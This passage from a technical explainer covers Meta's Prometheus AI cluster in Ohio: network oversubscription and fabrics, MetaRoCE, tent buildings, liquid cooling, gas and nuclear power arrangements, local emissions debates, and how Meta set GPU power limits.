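- Conditional route aggregation: switches normally advertise one summary route for a large group of machines. Under this rule they do so only while certain conditions hold, for example that they still have enough working links to those machines.

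Meta's engineers also work out what would happen if a BAG switch, a data hall or part of the power supply failed, and arrange the connections to limit the damage.

### What oversubscription means for training

At a ratio of 4.5:1, a GPU that normally has 800 gigabits per second gets 178 when every GPU in the building sends data to other buildings at once. That is about 22 gigabytes per second, a fortieth of its NVLink bandwidth. In Meta's NSF example, the ratio is 4.98:1, which leaves 161 gigabits per second. These are worst cases; if only a fifth of the GPUs send data out of the building at a given moment, the links can carry all their traffic at full speed.

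The published details of the DSF design imply a ratio of 9:1, not 4.5:1. An edge pod has 128 edge switches, each with sixteen 800-gigabit links to the layer above. With one pod, the building's 18,432 GPUs would share 2,048 links, or 89 gigabits per second for each GPU. Two edge pods per building, perhaps one for each plane, would give exactly 4.5:1, so Meta's description probably omits the second pod.

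#### Gradients can cross between buildings

Meta considers 4.5:1 sufficient because the way it divides models among GPUs sends little traffic through BAG. The traffic best suited to BAG is the exchange of gradients between model replicas, which happens once per step. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian report on Meta's October post, confirms that several replicas train at once in the cluster and that the computing spans several data centers. It doesn't describe how Meta distributes the replicas among buildings.

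A hypothetical example shows how little of this exchange has to leave a building. Two buildings with 18,432 GPUs each train a model that has a trillion parameters. Each replica occupies 1,152 GPUs, so there are 16 replicas per building. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is two terabytes, and every GPU holds a 1.7-gigabyte slice of it. The replicas can then average their gradients in three stages:

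1. In each building, the 16 GPUs that hold the same slice divide the work of adding up their versions. Each ends up with the building's total for one sixteenth of the slice, or 109 megabytes.
2. Each GPU swaps its 109 megabytes with a counterpart in the other building, and both calculate the overall average.
3. The 16 GPUs in each building send one another their finished parts.

The first and third stages together take about 33 milliseconds at 800 gigabits per second. The second takes 5 milliseconds at 178 gigabits per second and would take 1 at the full 800. Removing the oversubscription would therefore save only 4 of the 38 milliseconds but would require 4.5 times as many links between the building and BAG.

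This advantage would be lost if every GPU swapped its entire slice with the other building before any local averaging, because that swap alone would take 78 milliseconds. DSF makes the staged method easier because Meta arranges the connections between GPUs and rack switches to suit these hierarchical exchanges.

Reinforcement learning can also work across buildings, because the machines that generate attempts need a new copy of the model only occasionally. Even at 178 gigabits per second per GPU, one NVLink domain could send a two-terabyte model to another building in 1.25 seconds.

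#### Layers and experts should stay close together

Splitting a layer among GPUs creates far more traffic, so engineers usually keep the slices within one NVLink domain. Suppose each GPU sends 100 megabytes in each exchange, and a training step includes 400 exchanges, several for every layer. Each GPU then sends 40 gigabytes per step. Sending that much takes 44 milliseconds over NVLink, 400 milliseconds over the back-end network within a building, and 1.8 seconds between buildings at 178 gigabits per second.

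Distance would be a problem even with unlimited bandwidth. A signal takes 0.15 milliseconds to cross 30 kilometers of fiber. That delay hardly matters for one gradient swap per step, but 400 exchanges would add at least 60 milliseconds.

If a mixture-of-experts model has too many experts for one NVLink domain, engineers can spread them across several domains in the same building, though the links between domains have a ninth of NVLink's bandwidth. Sending the experts' traffic between buildings through BAG would usually be a poor choice.

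Pipeline parallelism is an intermediate option in which one group of GPUs handles the first layers of a model and each subsequent group handles the next layers. Data moves between groups only at these boundaries, so the back-end network can easily handle the traffic. This traffic could cross between buildings if necessary, but keeping each replica in one building is simpler and leaves the BAG links free for gradients.

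### MetaRoCE

In August 2026 Meta published a new way of sending RDMA traffic over Ethernet. *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard RoCE expects packets to arrive in order and without losses, which discourages spraying them across multiple paths. Bland's August 2025 slides, *AI Infra at Meta*, point out that long distances make this worse, because a fast, long connection has many packets in transit at once, so more of them can arrive out of order. Bland concluded that Meta needed custom transport software.

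In MetaRoCE, the network card does most of the work that switches do in DSF. The card spreads each connection's packets across many paths. Every packet in an RDMA write carries the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiving card can store the data as soon as it comes in, even if earlier packets haven't arrived yet.

The card selects a path by changing one of the packet header numbers that switches use in their hash. It tracks delay and congestion on each path separately. When a path slows or fails, the card moves its traffic to the others, and the rest of the connection continues.

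The protocol also doesn't use pause signals. Instead, it lets switches drop packets, and the sender resends them. With ordinary spraying, it's hard to tell whether a missing packet is lost or late. MetaRoCE numbers the packets on each path separately. Since packets on the same path should stay in order, a gap in the numbers shows that a packet was lost.

If Meta used MetaRoCE between buildings, BAG switches would no longer need to reserve a round trip's worth of memory for pause signals. Long cables would then be less of a problem, though deep buffers could still help absorb bursts of traffic. However, the network cards would be more complicated.

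It is not established whether Prometheus uses MetaRoCE. Srinivasan and colleagues say that Meta designed it for networks of a million GPUs, the number planned for Prometheus, but that doesn't prove Meta deployed it there. The cluster's GB200 systems have Nvidia ConnectX-7 network cards, and it's unclear whether these can run the protocol. AMD has also been involved with MetaRoCE. @Scale's conference program, *Networking 2026* (2026), lists speakers from Meta and AMD for the session that previewed the protocol's open-source release.

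### The Flattened Planar Fabric

In October 2026, Meta announced another fabric, the Flattened Planar Fabric (FPF). Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, describe it as a multiplane network that allows larger clusters with less delay. The two planes in Catalina come from its two network cards. A design with more planes can divide a GPU's bandwidth into several slower connections, each to a different plane.

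This can remove a layer of switches. Meta's newest switch, IceCube, has 128 ports at 800 gigabits per second. In a two-layer non-blocking network, each lower switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for upper switches, and each upper switch needs one port for every lower switch. The network can therefore have at most 128 lower switches with 64 GPUs each, or 8,192 GPUs in total.

If each GPU instead has four 200-gigabit-per-second connections, one to each of four planes, the same switch can divide its capacity into 512 ports at that speed. Two layers can then connect 512 × 256 = 131,072 GPUs, 16 times as many, with the same total bandwidth per GPU. A packet passes through at most three switches to reach any of them, compared with five in a three-layer fabric. FPF may use a different number of planes, but the principle is the same.

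The planes stay separate all the way to the network card, so switches can't move a packet from a busy plane to a quiet one. The card has to choose the plane, and it wastes much of the network's capacity if it spreads traffic badly. MetaRoCE would suit FPF well because it monitors every path and can quickly shift traffic between planes.

There is some indirect evidence that Meta already uses FPF. Sunkad and Baldonado say the new networking technologies directly support workloads such as Muse Wonder, which Meta trained on Prometheus, and they mention lessons from FPF that Meta has shared with its cloud partners. But their list also includes a standards initiative and a switch for Meta's own MTIA chips, so it can't be treated as a list of what Prometheus uses. The workload could also be running the finished model rather than training it.

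FPF is unlikely in most of the first phase because Meta was installing that phase's equipment in 2025 and early 2026, when it named DSF and NSF as the two fabrics below BAG. Replacing the network in a working building would be expensive and disruptive. FPF is more plausible in later phases, especially with Vera Rubin, whose higher network bandwidth would be easier to divide among several planes.

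## How were the site's buildings, cooling and electricity supply put in place?

To get the network's GPUs running quickly, Meta refitted old data centers, built new ones and put up large tents. It also combined sources of electricity, starting with the grid and then adding gas-fired plants that serve only its own buildings. Meta has bought nuclear power too, but that power goes to the regional grid, and many of the reactors haven't been built yet.

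### Old halls, new halls and tents

Refitting a conventional data center is quick because the building already has power and fiber. The Information reports that Meta sent specialist engineers into five of its traditional data centers to replace racks of CPUs with GPUs, which according to Meta took "a matter of months". This closely resembles the earlier cluster of 129,000 H100s, which was also in five emptied buildings. Perhaps that cluster was in New Albany, or the article may merge two projects. The drawback of refitting is that the old hall's power and cooling limit the new racks.

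The second kind of building avoids that problem but takes much longer. Zuckerberg has complained of concrete buildings that take four years, while Morales (2026), in *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*, gives two to three. Epoch AI's dates put the first new building at Prometheus at about three and a half years from clearing the land to switching on. A change of blueprint may have caused some of the delay. In 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, Meta dropped the H-shaped design it had used for a decade and adopted one optimized for AI.

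Meta used the rapid deployment structure, a long rectangular tent. Fast Company describes it as waterproof, puncture-proof fabric on an aluminum frame. The power and cooling equipment comes in prefabricated modules. Patel and colleagues say that Meta was inspired by xAI, which had built its Memphis data center unusually fast.

Morales says a tent takes three months to build, and satellite images are consistent with that. Construction at one part of the site began in September 2025, and by early May 2026 ten tents there looked complete and an eleventh was in progress, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*. Rabinovitsj, the Meta executive, told a conference in October 2025 that Prometheus was already running in tents, Fierce Network reported.

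The tents offer less physical protection than conventional data center buildings and lack most of the usual backup power. Zuckerberg calls them weatherproof, but fabric is a thin barrier for expensive equipment. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* estimates that each chip costs about $60,000. At two kilowatts per GPU, that is $30 million of chips per megawatt.

Data centers normally have diesel generators that start when the grid fails. Patel and colleagues found none in the tent design, and Data Centre Magazine (2026) calls this a calculated trade-off between speed and redundancy. The trade-off is more reasonable for training than for a website, because a training job that loses power can restart from its last checkpoint without anyone outside Meta noticing. But an outage in one tent can also halt every other building working on the same synchronized job.

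### How the heat gets out

A GB200 GPU can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small space heater, from a hand-sized package. Air can't practically remove that much heat, so both the old and new halls run liquid past the chips. For the same rise in temperature, a liter of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as a liter of air. If the coolant warms by 10 degrees Celsius, removing a Catalina rack's usual 49 kilowatts takes 1.2 liters of water or about four cubic meters of air per second.

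#### Air-assisted liquid cooling

The older halls have no pipes to bring liquid to the racks, so it circulates only between each GPU rack and the two cooling racks beside it:

1. Liquid flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks with narrow channels inside, pressed against the chips. It warms up as it passes.
2. Pumps send the warm liquid through hoses to the cooling racks.
3. Fans in the cooling racks blow air from the hall across radiators. The liquid gives up its heat to the air and returns to the chips.
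4. The building's ventilation carries the warm air away and supplies cooler air.

This works much like a car's cooling system. It cools the chips, but the building still has to remove just as much hot air, so the hall still needs those four cubic meters of air per second for every rack. It also takes a lot of floor space. The 83,000-GPU region in Ardestani and colleagues' paper would need about 4,600 cooling racks for its 2,300 GPU racks.

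#### Closed-loop liquid cooling

Lee and colleagues list closed-loop liquid cooling among the technologies that help Prometheus run efficiently. In a typical system of this kind, the heat stays in liquid until it leaves the building:

1. Liquid picks up heat from the chips through cold plates, as in the older halls.
2. It flows to a heat exchanger, where it warms a separate loop of water that serves the whole hall. The two liquids never mix.
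3. Pumps send the hall's water to cooling equipment outdoors.
4. The outdoor equipment releases the heat, and the cooled water goes back inside.

Fans usually still cool some parts of the servers, but the ventilation has far less heat to remove. Without the cooling racks, the hall also has room for more GPUs.

#### Water use

There is no public figure for Prometheus's water use. "Closed-loop" cooling means that the same liquid keeps circulating past the chips, but the term doesn't specify how the system releases heat outdoors. Fans that cool the pipes with dry air use almost no water after the first filling, while cooling towers that evaporate water can consume very large amounts, even though the liquid in the closed loop never escapes.

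Evaporating a liter of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so cooling 471 megawatts of computers (Epoch AI's estimate for the end of August 2026) by evaporation alone would take about 17 million liters a day. This is an upper limit, because no one has established that Prometheus uses evaporation at all. It is also unclear how much water the conventional halls evaporate, since air-cooled data centers often use some to cool incoming air on hot days.

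### The grid supplied the first buildings

Patel and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that Prometheus was drawing power through Meta's own substations, which step down the voltage from transmission lines. The local utility is AEP, and the lines are part of a regional grid that PJM operates across Ohio and many neighboring states. Meta has not published how much grid power the cluster uses.

A rough calculation suggests that the grid was still the site's main source of electricity in late 2026. With Epoch AI's usual allowance of 30 percent for cooling and other overheads, 471 megawatts of computers require about 610 megawatts for the whole site. Only one of Meta's dedicated gas plants was running by then, and it supplies 200 megawatts, which would leave about two thirds to the grid. Some of the buildings in Epoch AI's estimate may have been waiting for power, so the grid's share could be closer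 to half.

### Gas plants with no grid connection

Getting more electricity from the grid would have meant waiting, because a large new customer may need new transmission lines and a new power plant has to join a queue of projects seeking connections. Meta instead arranged for the pipeline company Williams to build gas-fired plants next to the data centers. These plants are "behind the meter", meaning they supply the customer directly, and they have no connection to the grid. Cleanview says that Meta signed a ten-year agreement with an option to extend.

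#### Socrates South and North

The first two plants are identical. The Ohio Power Siting Board, which rules on power plants of 50 megawatts or more, approved Socrates South in June 2025. Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025) describes it as a 20-acre plant on a 740-acre campus owned by Sidecat, a Meta affiliate. The plant began operating in August 2026.

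Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026), in *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity*, count 17 months from the plant's first filing to operation, with three for permits and 14 for construction. They compare this with a typical permitting time of 7.4 years for gas projects in PJM's region. Both campaign for off-grid power, and the comparison is not exact, because a plant with no grid connection skips the studies that a connection requires. The developers built off-grid to avoid those studies, and Fisher and Abi-Nader credit a 2025 Ohio law, House Bill 15, with giving developers the legal certainty to do so.

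Socrates North has been slower. The board approved it in September 2025, and Williams' *Socrates North and South Power Solution* (2025) gives the third quarter of 2026 as the target for both plants. Miller's *Tuesday hearing about a gas-fired power plant in Licking County* (2026) reports that Socrates North was still under construction in early October, just after that quarter ended.

Each plant has 15 gas turbines and 15 reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines. According to Cleanview's reading of the permit documents, the 30 machines can together produce up to 258 megawatts, although the plant is officially rated at 200. The largest turbines produce about 22 megawatts each, so the plant could still deliver its full 200 megawatts if two of them failed. The plant also has space for a mobile turbine to fill in during outages.

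Satellite images show 45 battery containers at each plant. Cleanview estimates that they can supply about 86 megawatts per plant, assuming they are the same Tesla model that Meta uses at another Ohio site. The batteries and spare generators partly replace the backup that the tents lack. They offer less protection against a fault that affects every generator at once, such as a break in the gas supply, because the data center has no grid connection.

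#### Two more plants

In June 2026, the siting board approved a third plant, the 250-megawatt Socrates the Younger. Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026) reports that the plant will occupy 109 acres and that Meta's affiliate will use the power. The *Notice of Proposed Major Utility Facility* from Will-Power, the Williams subsidiary developing the plant, gives a start date of the third quarter of 2028.

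Published figures for its batteries differ. Knox Pages gives 116 megawatts, while Will-Power's notice gives 339 megawatts with two hours of storage. The company may have changed the design during the review, or the figures may measure different things.

The fourth plant, NEO, would be the largest, with 500 megawatts of gas generation and 260 megawatts of batteries. Williams (2026) plans to start construction in early 2027 and begin operating the plant in the second quarter of 2028. In *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board*, a campaign appeal against the plant, Becker (2026) identifies Prometheus as its customer. The siting board had not ruled on NEO by early December 2026.

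If Williams builds all four, their combined rating will be 1,150 megawatts, about 86 percent of what the whole site would need in 2028. Most of the electricity physically supplied to Prometheus would then come from gas. The estimate of the site's needs uses Epoch AI's projection for the computers and the same 30 percent allowance.

### What the nuclear agreements provide

In January 2026, Meta announced agreements with three nuclear companies. World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* puts the total at up to 6.6 gigawatts of new and existing capacity by 2035. That is several times what Prometheus is meant to use, but most of it either already supplies the grid or is years away.

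The agreements with Vistra are due to supply power soonest. Nuclear Newswire's *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026) reports that Meta will buy 2,176 megawatts for 20 years from two working plants in Ohio, Perry and Davis-Besse. It will also buy 433 megawatts from upgrades at those plants and at a third plant, in Pennsylvania. Rallies' *Meta Locks in 6.6GW of Nuclear Power* dates the first deliveries to late 2026.

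The power is "delivered" only in an accounting sense. Under a power purchase agreement, the buyer pays for a plant's output, but the electricity enters the shared grid, and no one can direct it to a particular building. Perry and Davis-Besse already supplied the same grid before the agreement, so only the 433 megawatts of upgrades are new supply. Meta (2026) says its money will also extend the plants' operation. If the plants would otherwise have closed early, the benefit to the grid is much larger than the upgrades alone.

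The other two companies, Oklo and TerraPower, are developing new kinds of reactor. Oklo plans a 1.2-gigawatt group of small reactors on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. It might begin producing power around 2030. Meta's funding could support up to sixteen Oklo reactors and eight from TerraPower, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Meta’s new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026). Meta had also signed a 20-year agreement in June 2025 for power from an existing plant in Clinton, Illinois.

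The data center will draw its power from the regional grid, according to the City of New Albany's *Proposed Project*, a page of answers for residents. WYSU (2026) reported that Meta wanted nuclear energy to power Prometheus. That fairly describes what Meta is paying for, but none of the nuclear plants is in New Albany.

| Source | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regional grid | not published | supplying the site |
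| Socrates South (gas) | 200 MW | supplying the site since August |
| Socrates North (gas) | 200 MW | still under construction in October |
| Socrates the Younger (gas) | 250 MW | siting board approval; operation planned for Q3 2028 |
| NEO (gas) | 500 MW | no siting decision; operation planned for Q2 2028 |
| Vistra's existing reactors | 2,176 MW | supplying the grid; Meta's purchases due to start in late 2026 |
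| Vistra's upgrades | 433 MW | planned |
| Oklo's new reactors | 1,200 MW | planned for about 2030 |
| TerraPower's new reactors | up to eight reactors | planned for the early 2030s |

### Emissions and local opposition

All of Meta's gas plants in New Albany are, or will be, simple-cycle plants. A simple-cycle plant releases the hot exhaust from its turbines, whereas a combined-cycle plant uses it to make steam and generate more electricity from the same fuel. Becker points out that simple-cycle turbines are the least efficient type. They are also simpler to build, which matters because Meta is in a hurry.

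There are no public measurements yet of what Socrates South emits. The most detailed figures are for NEO, and they describe what its equipment could produce in a year:

| Pollutant | Potential emissions from NEO, tons per year |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 3,471,813 |
| Nitrogen oxides, which help form smog | 243.3 |
| Fine particles, which can enter the lungs | 197.1 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 189.1 |
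| Volatile organic compounds | 172.7 |

The greenhouse gas figure roughly equals the annual emissions of 700,000 American cars, but it is probably well above what the plant would produce. At a constant output of 500 megawatts, it works out to 0.79 tons per megawatt-hour, while around 0.6 is more typical for simple-cycle turbines. The figure is probably based on every generator running all year, including the spares. Actual emissions will depend on how hard Meta runs its GPUs and how often the spares are needed.

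Opponents also worry about the combined effect of many plants. The Ground Rules, a residents' website, lists seven gas plants totaling 1,936 megawatts in and next to New Albany's business park. If these include all four plants that Williams has built or planned for Prometheus, those four account for about 59 percent of the capacity. The website also estimates deaths linked to the plants' fine particles, but it assumes full output all year, so the estimate has the same upward bias as the emissions figures.

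The City of New Albany responds that the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency does consider combined effects. The agency adds each new plant to a computer model that already includes the earlier ones, then checks the result against federal air quality limits. It also has an air monitor at New Albany High School. The siting board must find that a plant has the smallest environmental impact achievable, considering cost and available technology. The board attached 36 conditions to its approval of Socrates the Younger.

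This is a real safeguard, but it depends on the model and on the plants staying within their permits. Several years of readings from local monitors would be better evidence, but Socrates South has run for only a few months.

The city can't approve or reject the plants, but it has been a party to the siting board's cases and says it succeeded in making its planning and zoning standards binding on the developers. Since April 2025, its rezoning approvals have excluded data centers as a main use of land. This limits future growth but doesn't affect the gas plants already under review.

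Local opposition grew in late 2026. Attendees told The Ground Rules that 65 to 70 people filled the chamber at the 3 November city council meeting and that eleven spoke about the gas plants. In December, the council said it had directed staff to hire an environmental consultant and draw up a plan for an air monitoring network. The Ground Rules criticized the council for giving no dates or budget.

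Ohio EPA scheduled three hearings on draft air permits for December. The first, on 1 December, was for a Will-Power plant on Clover Valley Road, almost certainly Socrates the Younger. It fell on the same evening as a city council meeting, and the city asked the agency to move it, but the agency said it could not. The second, on 17 December, is for NEO. The siting board may rule on NEO the same day, according to a tentative schedule cited in The Ground Rules. The third is for a plant proposed by another company, EdgeConneX.

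### Who pays for the power?

WYSU reported in January 2026 that data centers were driving up utility bills in Ohio. Chapman (2026) argues more broadly in *Hollow Promises in Ohio’s Silicon Heartland* that technology companies get tax exemptions and light regulation while residents pay more for energy. The city responds that Meta pays the full cost of the energy it uses.

Meta's data center could raise other customers' electricity bills even if Meta pays its own in full. In a wholesale electricity market, the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price for all buyers. If a grid can meet demand with plants that cost up to $50 per megawatt-hour, and a new data center makes it necessary to run one that costs $60, everyone who buys at the market price pays $60. Customers may also share the cost of new transmission lines.

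Fisher and Abi-Nader say the evidence that data centers raise electricity rates is mixed and inconclusive, but they agree that rapidly growing demand pushes prices up. They propose off-grid plants, for which the developer and the data center's owner pay for the generators, wires and fuel. When the state approved Socrates North, Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, similarly said it would help protect consumers from higher costs (quoted in the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025)).

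The argument holds only for the part of Prometheus that runs on Socrates South. That part needs no new transmission lines and doesn't compete for power on the wholesale market, though it does compete for natural gas. The buildings on the grid probably still use more electricity than the off-grid ones. The protection may also be temporary, because Cleanview expects Meta to connect the off-grid buildings to the grid once the ten-year agreement with Williams ends.

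It is unclear how much Prometheus has added to electricity bills. Its effect would be hard to separate from that of the 50 or more other data centers in the county, let alone those in the rest of PJM's territory.

The gas plants bring in tax revenue. The city says an outside company that owns a plant pays the full rate of a tax on utility property, without the abatements available to developments in the business park, and the money goes to schools, townships and other local bodies. Fisher and Abi-Nader put state and local tax revenue during the construction of Socrates South at $53 million. They also credit the project with more than 6,300 construction jobs and $640 million in wages and benefits. The jobs and wage figures look very high for a 14-month job on 20 acres, and may include work elsewhere in the economy.

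## How did Meta decide how many GPUs its power supply could support?

Meta chose to run its GPUs below their maximum power so that the same electricity supply could support more of them. A 150-megawatt region could run about 74,000 GB200s at full power. Limiting each GPU to 960 watts let Meta plan for 86,000, which Ardestani and colleagues projected would increase training output by about a tenth. Meta eventually installed about 83,000. The region is probably part of Prometheus, though that is an inference.

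### Planning for a chip that isn't on sale yet

The power supply of a finished data center is hard to increase, so planners treat it as fixed. In the 6 to 12 months before a new GPU becomes generally available, Meta has to choose a power limit, decide how many GPUs to buy, set aside power for the network, and start installing network and cooling equipment. It has little data from the vendor, so it relies heavily on its own projections.

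Too few GPUs leave electricity unused, and too many could overload a circuit breaker. *Dynamo*, an earlier Facebook paper on power management, explains that a tripped breaker can cause a long outage, so planners tend to be cautious and leave power unused.

Meta treated the power limit as something to optimize, rather than following the simplest cautious plan of reserving the maximum 1,200 watts for every GPU. It aimed to get the most training output from the region. The electricity bill was secondary because the buildings and GPUs cost far more.

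### The best power limit

Let *p* be the power limit of each GPU. The calculation needs three more quantities:

- *P* is the region's power budget for computing equipment.
- *f(p)* is the amount of training work one GPU does per second at that limit.
- *g(p)* is the total power the region must set aside per GPU, including a share of the CPUs, fans, network switches and other equipment.

The region can support *P / g(p)* GPUs, so:

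*total output = number of GPUs × output per GPU = P × f(p) / g(p)*

Since *P* is fixed, the best limit is the one with the highest *f(p) / g(p)*, which is the training work per watt of total power. Only part of that total depends on the limit:

*g(p) = 0.9 × (p + power for the other equipment)*

The factor of 0.9 is included because the components rarely all peak at the same time. The published formula divides by 0.9, which must be a mistake, because dividing would increase the allowance, while the paper's rack budget reduces it. The mistake doesn't affect the best limit, since it changes *g(p)* by the same proportion at every value of *p*.

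Ardestani and colleagues give the output per GPU and the total output at three limits. The other two columns follow from their figures. All values are relative to those at 1,200 watts.

| Power limit | Output per GPU | Number of GPUs | Total output | Output per watt of GPU power alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 W | 95 | 115 | 109 | 114 |
| 900 W | 88 | 120 | 106 | 117 |

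At 1,000 watts, each GPU does 5 percent less work than at 1,200 watts, but the region can support 15 percent more of them, so total output rises by 9 percent. Going down to 900 watts cuts each GPU's output by another 7 percent and makes room for only 5 percent more GPUs, so total output falls to 6 percent above its level at 1,200 watts.

The calculation has to use total power because every additional GPU also needs a CPU, network cards and a share of the switches, which use about the same power whatever the GPU's limit. The last column shows that 900 watts would look better than 1,000 if only GPU power were counted. The more of this other equipment each GPU needs, the higher the best limit. Catalina has twice as many CPUs as Nvidia's standard design, so its best limit is probably slightly higher.

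In the simulations, the best power limit was roughly 1,000 watts. Meta chose 960 watts, or 80 percent of the maximum, and later raised the limit to 1,020 after measuring the installed racks. Total output changes little near its peak, so an error of 40 watts at the planning stage reduced it only slightly.

This method maximizes output per watt, not per dollar. The 960-watt plan has 12,000 more GPUs than the 1,200-watt plan, and at Cleanview's estimate of $60,000 per chip, they would cost about $720 million. Meta would be buying 16 percent more GPUs for about 10 percent more output, which makes sense only if its power supply is a tighter limit than its budget. Otherwise, it would do better to run fewer GPUs at full power.

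The projected gain also assumes that one pre-training job uses every GPU in the region and that its output grows in proportion to their number. In practice, more GPUs mean more failures and more communication. If these reduced the larger cluster's output by an extra 8 percent, the 9 percent gain would disappear. A small job that uses a fixed number of GPUs runs slower at the lower limit.

### Why the GPUs lose so little speed

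A lower power limit mainly slows a GPU's arithmetic circuits. To stay under the limit, the GPU reduces its clock speed, the number of cycles it completes per second. It can then also run at a lower voltage. The power its circuits use for switching is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so if the clock speed falls by 10 percent and the voltage by 5 percent, switching power falls by about 19 percent.

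Many calculations don't fully use a GPU's arithmetic circuits. The relevant measure is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the GPU performs for each byte of input. Multiplying two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*n*³ operations. At one byte per number, the two tables contain 2*n*² bytes, so the intensity is about *n*. When the tables are small, the GPU does less arithmetic for each byte it fetches and spends more of its time waiting for data.

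Ardestani and colleagues found that the power limit made little difference to the speed of matrix multiplications with an intensity below about 1,500. Larger multiplications slowed down, but by a smaller percentage than the cut in power.

Other parts of training depend on how fast the GPU can read its memory. This bandwidth stays constant as the power limit falls from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, then drops by 15 percent by 800 watts. Limits below 1,000 watts are less attractive partly because they slow memory-bound work as well as arithmetic. Communication between GPUs is largely unaffected, because its speed depends on the network.

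Suppose a training step at 1,200 watts includes 60 milliseconds of large matrix multiplications, 25 of memory-bound work and 15 of waiting for the network. If the multiplications take 9 percent longer at 1,000 watts, the whole step goes from 100 to about 105 milliseconds, and the GPU loses only 5 percent of its output. These times are invented, but the 5 percent loss matches the projected one.

The 5 and 12 percent losses come from Meta's internal simulation of large pre-training jobs. Ardestani and colleagues present the curves for arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as empirical data but don't explain when or how Meta measured them. Meta couldn't check the projected cluster gain directly because that would have required building the region twice.

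*Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the general pattern. It measured 131 training runs on up to 32 of Nvidia's H200s, an earlier GPU with a maximum of 700 watts, and tested limits as low as 200 watts. In every job, output fell by a smaller percentage than power. The cause was also similar, as lower limits slowed the arithmetic circuits but left the memory's clock speed almost unchanged.

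However, the trade-off was less favorable than in Meta's projection. For pre-training mixture-of-experts models, the median job saved 1.43 percent of its power for every 1 percent of output it lost. Meta projected that cutting each GPU from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would save 16.7 percent of its power for a 5 percent loss of output, a ratio of 3.3. At a ratio of 1.43, the same cut would reduce each GPU's output by almost 12 percent, and the region's gain would shrink from 9 percent to about 1 percent.

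The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because Colangelo and colleagues averaged their results over much larger reductions in power, where GPUs lose speed faster, and used smaller models on a different chip. Still, the comparison shows how much Meta's plan depended on the GB200 losing little speed when run slightly below its maximum power.

Chip vendors now offer similar choices. Nvidia has a "MaxP" setting for the highest GPU power and a "MaxQ" setting for the best performance per watt. For running finished models, Nvidia reports that its power software and related techniques let operators budget 90 kilowatts for a GB200 rack instead of 125, so the same power supply can support 39 percent more racks without reducing each one's output. By the same measure, Meta's lower limit allowed only about 13 percent more. But Nvidia tested a different workload and also moved unused power between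 racks, and it says training leaves less power to spare.

### From 150 megawatts to 83,000 GPUs

The region's five buildings have four data halls each, and every hall has three main switchboards, for a total of 60. Meta had historically planned for 2.5 megawatts of computing equipment on each, or 150 megawatts in total. For this region it planned for 2.7, which is 8 percent more. The published budget then works out as follows:

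| Step | Power left |
|---|---|
| Start with 60 switchboards at 2.7 MW each | 162.0 MW |
| Subtract 10 percent for the network | 145.8 MW |
| Subtract 10 MW of "region turn-up power" | 135.8 MW |
| Subtract 13 percent for support servers and the cooling racks | 118.1 MW |

Ardestani and colleagues list the network's share as 8 percent, but only 10 percent reproduces their totals. They don't define "region turn-up power".

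A Catalina rack with 36 GPUs at 960 watts each has a power budget of 49.6 kilowatts. Dividing the remaining 118.1 megawatts by that figure gives about 2,380 racks, or 86,000 GPUs. The region has about 1.9 kilowatts for each GPU, roughly twice the GPU's own limit. Each switchboard has another 300 kilowatts for ventilation and other mechanical systems in the building. Including that power, the switchboards have a planned capacity of 180 megawatts, or about 2.2 kilowatts for each of the 83,000 GPUs that Meta installed.

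The same method gives a comparison with the older H100:

| | H100 at 700 W | GB200 at 1,200 W | GB200 at 960 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per rack | 16 | 36 | 36 |
| Power budget per rack | 17.7 kW | 56.2 kW | 49.6 kW |
| GPUs in the region | 108,000 | 74,000 | 86,000 |
| Output per GPU | 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Output of the region | 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The region can support 108,000 H100s or, at 960 watts each, 86,000 GB200s. Each GB200 does 2.4 times the work of an H100, so the total output with GB200s is 1.9 times as high. Choosing the newer chip therefore raises output much more than choosing the best power limit, which adds about 11 percent.

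Some of the published figures are slightly inconsistent. At 56.2 kilowatts per rack, 118.1 megawatts would be enough for almost 76,000 GB200s at full power, not the published 74,000. That would reduce the benefit of the lower limit from 11 to 9 percent, the same gain the simulation gave for 1,000 watts. The rack power listed for the H100 would support 116,000 GPUs, not the published 108,000. The lower number seems to include the 8 percent increase in switchboard power, although the table lists no such increase for the H100. With 116,000 H100s as the baseline, the advantage of the GB200 region falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.8.

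The 108,000 H100s are a planning figure. The H100 cluster that Meta actually built, also in five emptied buildings, had 129,000 GPUs, according to Meta (2025). At the budget in the table, their racks alone would have needed 143 megawatts. Perhaps those buildings had more power, or Meta reserved less of it for other equipment. 83,000 GB200s would do about 1.5 times as much pre-training work as that cluster.

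Meta installed about 83,000 GPUs instead of 86,000 because factors other than power also limited the number. Ardestani and colleagues give the example of the back-end network's switches, which have a fixed number of ports. Floor space can also limit it. The projected gain from using 83,000 GPUs instead of 74,000 at full power is about 8 percent.

Sharing the power budgeted for the missing 3,000 GPUs among the rest would allow each about 60 watts more, enough to raise the limit from 960 to 1,020 watts. Meta later chose the same limit, though it based that decision on measured power use.

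### How uneven racks strand power

Having enough power for the whole region isn't sufficient, because each rack can only use what reaches it through a chain of electrical equipment:

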